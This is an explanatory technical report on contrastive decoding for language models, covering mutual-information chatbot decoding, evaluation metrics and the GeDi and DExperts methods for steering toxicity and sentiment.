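# Contrastive decoding: generating text by comparing the predictions of language models

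## What does it mean to contrast two language models, and why not take the likeliest text?

Contrastive decoding is a group of methods for generating text with language models. A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Most programs choose words using one model's estimates. Contrastive methods compare two or more sets of estimates before choosing each word, and favour words that score highly under one model or prompt but not another. These methods do not alter the models themselves. The name comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which subtracted a small model's scores from a large one's, though chatbot researchers had used similar arithmetic since 2016.

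### How scores become text

Language models work in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z_v / t) / Σ_w exp(z_w / t)

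Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature. Setting t = 1 gives the model's unmodified probabilities. Lowering t shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

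A decoding method picks one token and appends it, and the model then runs again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

One way to decode is to search for a passage whose token probabilities have a high product. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it can miss a more likely passage that opens with an unlikely word and continues with very likely ones. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the several partial texts with the highest total probability at each step. Neither method is certain to find the most likely passage.

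The alternative is to sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Pure sampling draws from the entire vocabulary, while top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens. A fixed k works badly in some contexts, because the number of suitable next words can range from one to hundreds. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, therefore draws from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total p, so the set grows when the probability is spread over more tokens.

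### Likely text repeats and sampled text wanders

Search works well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation, but it fails badly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with at least three occurrences of the same phrase. They also computed perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

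| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 beams) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Language models assign repetitive text a higher probability than text people write, so better search would not help. Li and colleagues found an average log-probability of −0.79 per token for repetitive text and −3.20 for human text from Wikipedia, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 45% and 4%. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is intrinsic to language, since people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that each time a phrase recurs, the probability of the next recurrence rises.

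The likeliest text also tends to be short, because every extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1. With 64 or more beams, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

Li and colleagues reported that when GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, generated text by maximising likelihood, 71% of its four-word sequences were repeats. For GPT-3 Davinci, a much larger model, the share was still 40%.

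Sampling avoids most of the repetition, but the text strays from the subject. The tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together are likely enough that one gets sampled now and then. Once a bad token is in the text, the model has to continue from it. Li and colleagues show a nucleus sample that starts with a Sonic the Hedgehog video game, turns into an email and ends by praising a singer. Sampling from GPT-2 XL scored 0.56 on their coherence measure, which compares the meaning of prompt and continuation and has a maximum of 1. GPT-3 Davinci, a larger model, repeated itself less but scored 0.57, so it drifted about as much.

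Those results describe models from 2019 to 2022, and progress since then has been uneven. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics. Under greedy decoding, some instruction-tuned models barely looped, but all the reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, did loop. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and its 32-billion-parameter counterpart in 37%. Qwen's developers tell Qwen3 users not to use greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can cause "endless repetitions".

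Sampling reduces these loops but doesn't eliminate them. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a degeneration rate of 26.6% for one model under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens near the start of the loop cut the greedy rate to 10.8%, which suggests that a few token choices strongly affect whether the text degenerates.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that under default sampling settings, ordinary prose prompts led to loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Prompts for structured output led to loops in 21% and 16%, respectively. Nucleus sampling partly causes these loops. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop reaches a probability of 0.9, the model can sample only that token and cannot escape the loop.

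### The general formula

Contrastive methods change the scores first and then search or sample as usual. In their general form they compute, for every token v:

adjusted logit(v) = base logit(v) + β × (expert logit(v) − subtracted logit(v))

The base model is the one whose predictions the method adjusts. The expert is the model or prompt that supplies the predictions the method adds. The expert and the base are often the same model. The bracket is the contrast term, and its weight, β, is the contrast strength. When β = 0, the base model's predictions are unchanged. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), defines contrastive decoding this way. Individual papers write the formula differently, and a later section converts between their notations.

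In terms of probabilities, the addition becomes a multiplication. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in that distribution, and softmax ignores such constants. Hence:

new p(v) = p_base(v) × [p_expert(v) / p_subtracted(v)]^β / Z

Each token's original probability is multiplied by the ratio of the expert's probability to the subtracted model's, raised to the power β. Z scales the results so that they add up to 1. A token becomes more likely if its ratio is high compared with the other tokens' ratios.

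Take an invented case with only two possible tokens. The text so far reads "She opened the door and then opened the". A large model, serving as both base and expert, gives "door" a probability of 0.6 and "letter" 0.4. A small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1:

- "door": 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4
- "letter": 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6

Dividing both by their sum, 2, gives 0.2 for "door" and 0.8 for "letter". Greedy decoding from the large model alone would have repeated "door", but after the contrast it takes "letter". Both models rank "door" first, but the order flips because the small model favours it much more strongly. In logits, "letter" trails "door" by about 0.4 in the large model and by 2.2 in the small one, and ends up 1.4 ahead after the contrast. At β = 0.5 the change is milder, with "letter" at 0.62.

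A ratio can also be large when both probabilities are tiny. Many of these methods therefore first apply a plausibility mask, which removes tokens that are far less likely under the expert than its top choice.

The methods fall into three families, according to what they subtract:

- A model of text in general. The subtracted scores show how probable a reply would be whatever the prompt, so stock phrases that fit anywhere lose ground. This began in dialogue systems.
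- A model of unwanted text, called an anti-expert. *DExperts* (2021) is the standard example. It pairs an expert trained on non-toxic text with an anti-expert trained on toxic text, and does the same for positive and negative sentiment.
- A smaller general model, called an amateur. Li and colleagues reasoned that small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more than large ones, so that whatever a small model favours unusually strongly is suspect.

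This report does not cover contrastive search or contrastive training, which have similar names but compare a model's internal representations of tokens instead of predictions.

### Measuring the output

Claims about these methods rest on a handful of measures, all of which have known faults.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-token sequences in the output divided by the total number of such sequences. If a text contains 200 two-token sequences and 150 of them are different, its distinct-2 is 0.75. Li and colleagues multiply distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 together and call the product diversity. The measure detects loops but not nonsense, so a string of random words scores close to 1. Short texts also tend to score higher than long ones, because long texts have more chances to repeat a phrase.

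Low perplexity can be a misleading sign of fluency, although researchers usually treat it as a reliable one. In the table above, greedy decoding and beam search have the lowest values. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, built text by randomly joining the ten most common four-word sequences in Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 Large gave this text a perplexity of about 4.5, against 25.6 for real paragraphs. They also found that GPT-2 models tend to score their own output too favourably. GPT-2 Small assigned lower perplexity to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself than to text from the larger versions, while OPT-2.7B, an outside model, ranked them in the opposite order.

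It is more sensible to aim for human-like perplexity than for low perplexity, but Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed in *MAUVE* that this target is also easy to game. They generated the first 15% of a text at random, then chose the remaining tokens to steer the running perplexity towards the human value, and the resulting text's perplexity came within 0.05 of that value.

The 0.56 above is an embedding coherence score. A separate model converts the prompt and the continuation into vectors that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The score detects drift from the prompt's topic, but a text that keeps repeating its opening sentence can still score well. In Li and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia prompts, greedy decoding from GPT-2 XL scored 0.62 and nucleus sampling 0.57. Some papers instead use "coherence" to mean the average log-probability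 that a large model assigns to the continuation given the prompt. This measure favors repetition even more, because models assign high probability to repetitive text.

MAUVE compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts. A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, typically 500. The share of each set's texts in each group gives two distributions, P for people and Q for the machine. MAUVE mixes them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and computes two divergences for each mixture. KL(Q|R) is high if the machine writes things that people would not, and KL(P|R) is high if it fails to write things that people would. Plotting exp(−c·KL(Q|R)) against exp(−c·KL(P|R)) as λ varies gives a curve, where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. It is at most 1, and a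 higher score means the machine text is closer to human text. Pillutla and colleagues obtained 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.88 for pure sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

MAUVE's correlation with human judgements of how human-like a text seems was 0.95, against 0.74 for distinct-4, but the comparison covered only GPT-2 models with pure or nucleus sampling, so it is weak evidence about contrastive methods. The score also depends heavily on how a text ends. When He and colleagues replaced ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones, MAUVE fell from 0.961 to 0.949; when they did the same at the end, it fell to 0.005. Using a different model, RoBERTa, to make the vectors largely fixed this. MAUVE can also miss surface errors. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that deleting every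 "a" and "the" made no significant difference to the score.

Human preference is the usual standard for checking MAUVE scores, and the two sometimes disagree. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL. For news text, contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, 92 to 84 out of 100, yet human graders preferred contrastive search in 68.5% of pairs and contrastive decoding in 29.5%. Su helped develop contrastive search, and there were only four graders, but the gap is wide.

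The results also depend on what graders are asked. Su and Xu asked which text a person was more likely to have written, whereas Li and colleagues asked separately about fluency and coherence. Neither asked whether the text was accurate. A grader who sees one pair at a time also can't tell whether a system writes much the same thing for everyone.

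## How did subtracting a general language model make chatbot replies less dull?

Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s answered many messages with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, documented the problem and proposed subtracting a general language model's scores to fix it. (Lead author Jiwei Li is not the Li of *Contrastive Decoding*.) They trained a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads a message and writes a reply word by word, on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles. They then used a beam search, which kept 200 partial replies at a time, to rank possible answers to three simple questions.

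| Question | Top-ranked reply | A specific reply lower down |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | I'm going home. (−1.09) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) |

The scores are average log-probabilities per token, so a score closer to zero means a more likely reply. The model could produce sensible answers but ranked them too low. "I don't know" occurs in only 0.45% of the training sentences, but in a larger test, that phrase and three similar ones, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of all replies.

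### Why the likeliest reply is a dull one

A remark in conversation has many good replies that mean different things, whereas a sentence has only a few good translations, which all mean much the same. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "I would add Metropolis to the list", to which people might reply by praising the film, naming its director or asking whether it is based on a book.

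The model's probability is split among many specific replies. In an invented example, a model answering "How old are you?" gives each of 40 ages a probability of 2% and gives "I don't know" 5%. The ages total 80%, but the most likely single reply is still "I don't know". Training rewards this pattern because, as *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) explains, a bland reply fits many contexts and so is rarely a bad mistake.

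Wu and colleagues tried to derive the effect mathematically. They split the log-probability of a reply into one term for choosing its words and another for ordering them. If a message has K valid replies, the word-choice term is at most about log(1/K), and the best strategy is to favour words that many of the replies share. They argue that the ordering term hardly depends on the message. The derivation is better read as an explanation than as a proof, because it treats the words of a reply as independent and makes rough assumptions about word frequencies.

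### From likelihood to mutual information

Call the message S, for source, and the reply T, for target. Ordinary decoding looks for the reply with the highest log p(T|S). Li, Galley and colleagues replaced this goal with maximum mutual information (MMI), an idea from speech recognition. The mutual information between one message and one reply is:

log [ p(S,T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ]

The joint probability p(S,T) equals p(T|S) × p(S), so p(S) cancels and leaves:

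log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T) is the reply's probability when the model sees no message, which a general language model of replies can estimate. (Later methods get both terms from one model, by running it with and without the prompt.) The difference is large only if the message makes the reply much more likely than usual. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the penalty:

score(T) = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

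When λ = 0, this is ordinary decoding. In the general formula for contrastive methods, the model that takes the message as input is both base and expert, and λ corresponds to β / (1 + β). Setting λ to 0.5 therefore ranks replies in the same order as setting the contrast strength β to 1, and β grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

To continue the invented example, let "I don't know" have a general probability of 1 in 100 and "Twenty-five" 1 in 10,000. With λ = 0.5, each reply's probability is divided by the square root of its general probability:

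- "I don't know": 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5
- "Twenty-five": 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

"Twenty-five" now wins, and it would do so for any λ above about 0.2.

Bayes' theorem gives a second way to write the same score. It states that:

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Substituting this into the score gives:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The message is the same for every candidate reply, so the last term cannot affect the ranking and drops out:

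score(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply, or how easily one could guess the question from the answer. It is higher for "Twenty-five", which narrows the question down a good deal, than for "I don't know", which could follow almost anything. In this form, λ sets the balance between how well a reply suits the message and how well it reveals it. At λ = 1 only p(S|T) counts, so a reply can score highly by repeating the message.

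### Two decoding algorithms

The two formulas are mathematically equivalent but lead to different algorithms. Both algorithms use models trained in the ordinary way and apply the new score only when generating text, so changing λ requires no retraining.

The anti-language-model version, MMI-antiLM, subtracts log p(T) token by token during beam search. The difficulty is that a general language model gives high probability to anything fluent, so subtracting its scores also rewards bad grammar. In theory a λ below 1 should prevent this, because p(T|S) ought to penalise an ungrammatical reply more than the subtraction rewards it. In practice ungrammatical replies still got through. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore limited the penalty to the start of the reply:

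score(T) = Σ_k log p(t_k | S, earlier tokens) − λ Σ_k g(k) log p(t_k | earlier tokens)

The weight g(k) is 1 for the first few tokens and 0 afterwards. The first words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalising them varies the reply most. Grammatical errors tended to come late, especially in long sentences, where the message has less influence on the next word. A gradual decline in g(k) worked no better than a sudden cut-off. The paper prints g(k) as a factor in a product of probabilities, but a single zero would then make the whole product zero, so g(k) must weight the log-probabilities, as it does here.

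The bidirectional version, MMI-bidi, cannot work token by token, because p(S|T) requires a finished reply. It has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary beam search with p(T|S), keeping 200 partial replies, to collect a long list of finished candidates.
2. Score each candidate with a backward model, which has the same design but learns to predict messages from replies.
3. Combine the two scores and output the candidate with the highest total.

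The candidates come from ordinary decoding, so they are usually grammatical. But reranking can't find a good reply that is missing from the list. A beam of 20 still yielded 173 candidates on average, and cutting the beam from 200 to 20 lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, only from 5.90 to 5.76. (Those figures don't match the 5.22 in the paper's main results, so only the comparison between them is informative.)

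Both versions also include a term for reply length. An automatic search set the weights to maximise BLEU on a separate set of conversations.

### What the experiments found

The main test used Twitter conversations. The models trained on 23 million snippets from the summer of 2012, and the test set had 2,114 conversations, each with several human replies for comparison.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
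|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Phrase-based translation system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Translation system with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

Compared with the beam-search baseline, MMI-antiLM raised BLEU by 13% and distinct-2 by 64%, and MMI-bidi raised them by 21% and 152%. Part of MMI-antiLM's gain in distinct-2 can be achieved without contrast, since greedy decoding from the same ordinary model reaches 0.148, and MMI-antiLM scores only 18% higher than that. The test set also suited the method, because its compilers selected partly for interesting replies, and dull replies rarely overlap with those.

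The ranking reversed on film dialogue. The models were trained on subtitles, but subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the test used about 2,000 exchanges from film scripts, each with one reference reply.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| MMI-antiLM | 1.74 (+36%) | 0.0184 (+229%) | 0.0660 (+385%) |
| MMI-bidi | 1.44 (+13%) | 0.0103 (+84%) | 0.0303 (+123%) |

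These percentages are calculated from the paper's raw scores, which don't match two of the gains it reports: 28.2% in BLEU for MMI-bidi and 407% in distinct-2 for MMI-antiLM. Li, Galley and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ordinary model, which was so conservative on film dialogue that even with 200 beams, its candidate lists contained little but dull replies for the backward model to rerank.

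The human evaluation covered only MMI-bidi, on 1,000 Twitter messages with five judges per pair of replies. Its average advantage was 0.11 over the beam-search baseline (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), 0.08 over greedy decoding and 0.29 over the translation system. The judges were told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the comparison measured what the method optimises. In a separate rating of overall quality, without that instruction, MMI-bidi averaged 3.84 out of 5, but no other system was rated.

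The sample replies are livelier but not always better. When asked "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary model answered "I don't know", while MMI-antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But MMI-antiLM replied to "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world.", and when a Twitter user asked how long it takes to learn a drill, MMI-bidi answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!"

### Are more varied replies better?

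The Twitter results themselves show that variety is not quality. The translation systems had the highest distinct-2 scores, and the judges liked them least.

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that MMI treated two problems, uninformative replies and a lack of diversity, as one. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest" is diverse but uninformative, while one that always answers "I like music", and never "I like jazz", is informative but not diverse. Distinct-n cannot distinguish these cases, and it also ignores how often each word occurs. For a 100-word output with only two different words, distinct-1 is 0.02 whether each appears 50 times or one of them appears 99 times.

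Other automatic scores are doubtful too. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019), many of them kept improving after the model had begun to overfit its training data. Human ratings depend on how people are asked to judge. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes chatbots adjusted to use rarer words. Judges found them more interesting than the baseline in side-by-side comparisons, but not when people rated each conversation separately.

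The best evidence for MMI from human judges comes from a later, stronger model. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, sampled 16 replies to each message, and kept the one from which a backward model could best predict the message. Judges preferred these replies to the same model's ordinary ones by 54% to 41% for informativeness and by 52% to 40% for relevance. Distinct-2 rose from 0.26 to 0.46, while BLEU fell slightly. The selected replies were about 40% longer, at 17 words against 12. The comparison did not control for length, so it's unclear how much of the preference is due to mutual information.

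A better single reply doesn't guarantee a better conversation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other until one gave a dull reply or repeated itself. Conversations lasted 2.68 turns on average with ordinary models and 3.40 with MMI models. In one MMI conversation, the two copies got stuck repeating the same two lines, each saying that the other made no sense.

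### Training for mutual information directly

MMI decoding leaves the underlying model as dull as before. It also requires an extra backward model, a large beam of 200 and weights that need tuning, as Jiang and de Rijke (2018) point out in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*. They suggest that the model may be dull because it is over-confident. In two plots of replies to one message, its top probabilities kept growing as the reply went on, and the last words were repetitive or irrelevant. They proposed penalising over-confidence during training but had not yet tested this.

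Zhang, Galley and colleagues instead put mutual information into the training itself, in a method called adversarial information maximization (AIM). Computing the true mutual information would require the exact probability of each message given each generated reply, which nobody knows. AIM trains a backward model q(S|T) to approximate it and uses the identity:

I(S;T) = H(S) + E[log q(S|T)] + E[KL]

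H(S) is the entropy of the messages, which depends only on the data. The KL term measures how far q is from the true distribution and is never negative, so the sum of the first two terms is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Raising E[log q(S|T)], the average log-probability of the right message, raises this bound. The chatbot is therefore rewarded when the backward model can recover the message from its reply.

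That reward encourages informative replies. To encourage diverse ones, AIM adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish human replies from generated ones while the chatbot learns to produce replies that the discriminator classifies as human. A dual version, DAIM, trains the forward and backward models together, because a backward model can also become bland and predict the same message for every reply.

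| Reddit test | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.85 | 0.153 |
| MMI-bidi | 1.87 | 0.127 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.205 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.220 |
| People | – | 0.616 |

On this data, MMI-bidi had a lower distinct-2 score than the ordinary model, so the 2015 gain was not repeated, although distinct-1 and an entropy-based measure of diversity did rise. On Twitter data, MMI-bidi scored 0.105 on distinct-2, compared with 0.084 for the ordinary model and 0.092 for AIM.

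The human judges saw hardly any difference between the systems. They chose DAIM over MMI-bidi for informativeness 51.6% of the time, AIM over MMI-bidi 50.4% of the time, and MMI-bidi over the ordinary model 51.0% of the time. Human replies beat DAIM's in 61.5% of comparisons. AIM took about 2.5 times as long to train as the ordinary model, and DAIM about 3.5 times as long, which is a lot of extra training for a gain of a point or two.

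Training for mutual information can also go wrong. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the backward model's score as the only reward for DialoGPT, the chatbot learned to repeat the user's message, which is the extreme case of λ = 1. *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* (2020) reports that when the backward model kept learning during training, it came to predict messages better from machine replies than from real ones, and so gave lower rewards to replies that looked human.

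Li, Monroe and colleagues had more success by making mutual information only half of the reward. The other half rewarded replies that were easy to answer and added something new. Their simulated conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns, and judges preferred them to MMI conversations by 72% to 12%. For single replies, the margin was only 40% to 36%.

### Dull replies in 2025 and 2026

Current chatbots rarely answer "I don't know" when asked their name, but different people who make the same request still get much the same answer, even from different models.

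In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated replies score between 0.1 and 0.2. The similarity between different models' replies averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

These numbers overstate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but neither study collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, which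 undercuts the original conclusion that only changes to training would fix the problem.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided similarity scores by asking 105 models for single words. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of American students in an older survey gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories, although the students had a different task, which was to list as many examples as they could. In three families of open models, most of the shift towards common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example conversations. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and hardly changed later. Asking for something unusual helped only a little. When 44 models had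 to name an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

MMI would probably not fix this. It penalises replies that fit any message, and "oak" fits very few. The request makes "oak" far more likely than it is in general, so its mutual information with the request is high.

Longer replies offering emotional support show the same pattern. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that a single template, built mainly from paraphrase, reassurance and advice, matched 83% to 90% of replies from three 2024 models and 60% to 83% of replies in a second sample from newer models. Yet people rated the first group of replies as more empathic than human replies, with averages of 4.14 to 4.20 compared with 3.71. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), AI supporters scored about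 0.18 to 0.20 for novelty, compared with 0.35 to 0.49 for people. MMI would probably not penalise this template either, because a reply that opens by paraphrasing the message makes the message easy to guess.

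## How do expert and anti-expert models steer toxicity and sentiment?

MMI penalises replies that would fit any message, whatever their tone. To control tone, a contrast needs one set of predictions for the kind of text the user wants and another for the kind to avoid. Two systems did this for GPT-2, which was trained on web pages and could follow a harmless prompt with insults or slurs. *GEDI* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) got both sets from one model by giving it two different labels, while *DExperts* used a separate model for each set.

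### GeDi: one model, two labels

GeDi relies on a class-conditional language model, which is trained to generate different text depending on a label. Krause and colleagues made one by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on texts labelled as toxic or non-toxic, or as positive or negative. They then used it to guide GPT-2 XL, which is over four times as large.

At each step the guide runs twice on the text so far, once with the wanted label c and once with the unwanted label c̄. This gives the probability of the text plus each candidate token v under both labels. If the two labels are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the extended text belongs to the wanted class:

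P(c | text, v) = P(text, v | c) / [P(text, v | c) + P(text, v | c̄)]

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability by this number, raised to a power ω that sets the strength, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(v) ∝ p_base(v) × P(c | text, v)^ω

Suppose, in an invented example, that the text so far is "The film was", and the base model gives "superb" a probability of 0.1 and "dull" 0.3. Under the positive label the guide gives them 0.08 and 0.02, and under the negative label 0.02 and 0.08. If the text so far is equally likely under both labels, the class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With ω = 2:

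- "superb": 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064
- "dull": 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012

"Superb" is now about five times as likely as "dull". A word like "cinematic" is common in all film reviews, so the guide might give it a probability of 0.05 under both labels. Its class probability is then 0.5, and being common in reviews gives it no advantage.

An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary to produce these numbers, whereas GeDi runs the guide twice. Krause and colleagues also adjust the probabilities for the length of the text and filter out tokens with low class probabilities. They train the guide partly as a classifier, so that it learns to distinguish the labels as well as to generate text for each one.

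GeDi's weight is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Ignoring the length adjustment, when a token makes the unwanted label far more likely, the weight is close to the ratio of the two label probabilities raised to the power ω, as in the general contrast formula with β = ω. When the text clearly belongs to the wanted class, the weight is close to 1 for every token, so GeDi barely changes the base model's predictions.

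To test whether shared habits cancel, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on film reviews and had it steer the openings of book chapters. When the guide wrote positive text alone, human raters thought 55% to 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When it steered GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2%. The steered text scored 3.65 to 3.85 out of 5 for positivity, against 3.18 for GPT-2 XL alone. In a separate test on toxicity, raters scored 100 samples per system from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, and the two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13 with no loss of linguistic quality.

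### DExperts: a product of experts

DExperts applies the general contrast formula to its two fine-tuned models, adding β times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to the base model's logits. In terms of probabilities, this is a product of experts, which combines models by multiplying their predictions. Multiplying is stricter than averaging. If one model assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and another assigns it almost zero, the average is still about 0.3, but the product is close to zero. The anti-expert's probability is a divisor in the product, so a token scores high if the base model and the expert assign it a high probability and the anti-expert assigns it a low one.

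Unlike GeDi's weight, the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's has no upper limit, so the order of operations matters. DExperts first restricts the base model's predictions to the nucleus, as in nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Then it adds the contrast and samples from the remaining tokens.

Suppose the base gives an absurd token a probability of 0.00001, the expert 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.00001. The expert's probability is 100 times the anti-expert's, so with β = 2 the token's weight rises 10,000-fold, to 0.1. If the base gives a sensible token 0.2 and the other two models agree on it, its weight stays at 0.2. The absurd token therefore goes from 20,000 times less likely than the sensible one to half as likely. Cutting the tail at this point would not remove the absurd token, because it is no longer in the tail. Cutting the tail before the contrast sets the token's logit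 to minus infinity, which the contrast cannot change.

The cut also limits what steering can do. If every token in the nucleus leads somewhere unpleasant, DExperts can only choose among them.

### The detoxification experiment

*DExperts* fine-tuned GPT-2 models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. It trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, and β was 2.0.

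The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. For each prompt, each system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The perplexities were computed with GPT-2 XL.

| System | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
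|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the base model's internal state at every step. It was so slow that the team ran it on only 1,000 prompts. DAPT trains the base model further on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web documents.

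With large experts, DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters and raised perplexity by 27%. Plain GPT-2's score of 0.520 would correspond to about 3% of its continuations being toxic if each carried the same risk, so it doesn't mean that half its output was toxic.

GeDi did worse on both counts, but its perplexity of 60.03 is probably due in part to a penalty on repeated words, which pushes the model towards less expected words. The team ran GeDi with its recommended settings, which include this penalty, while the other systems did not have it.

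The non-toxic expert achieved little by itself, but it is useful when contrasted with the anti-expert. The anti-expert-only version uses the base model as the expert, so the formula becomes (1 + β) × base logit − β × anti-expert logit. The subtraction then removes everything that distinguishes toxic comments from ordinary web text, including the informal style of online comments.

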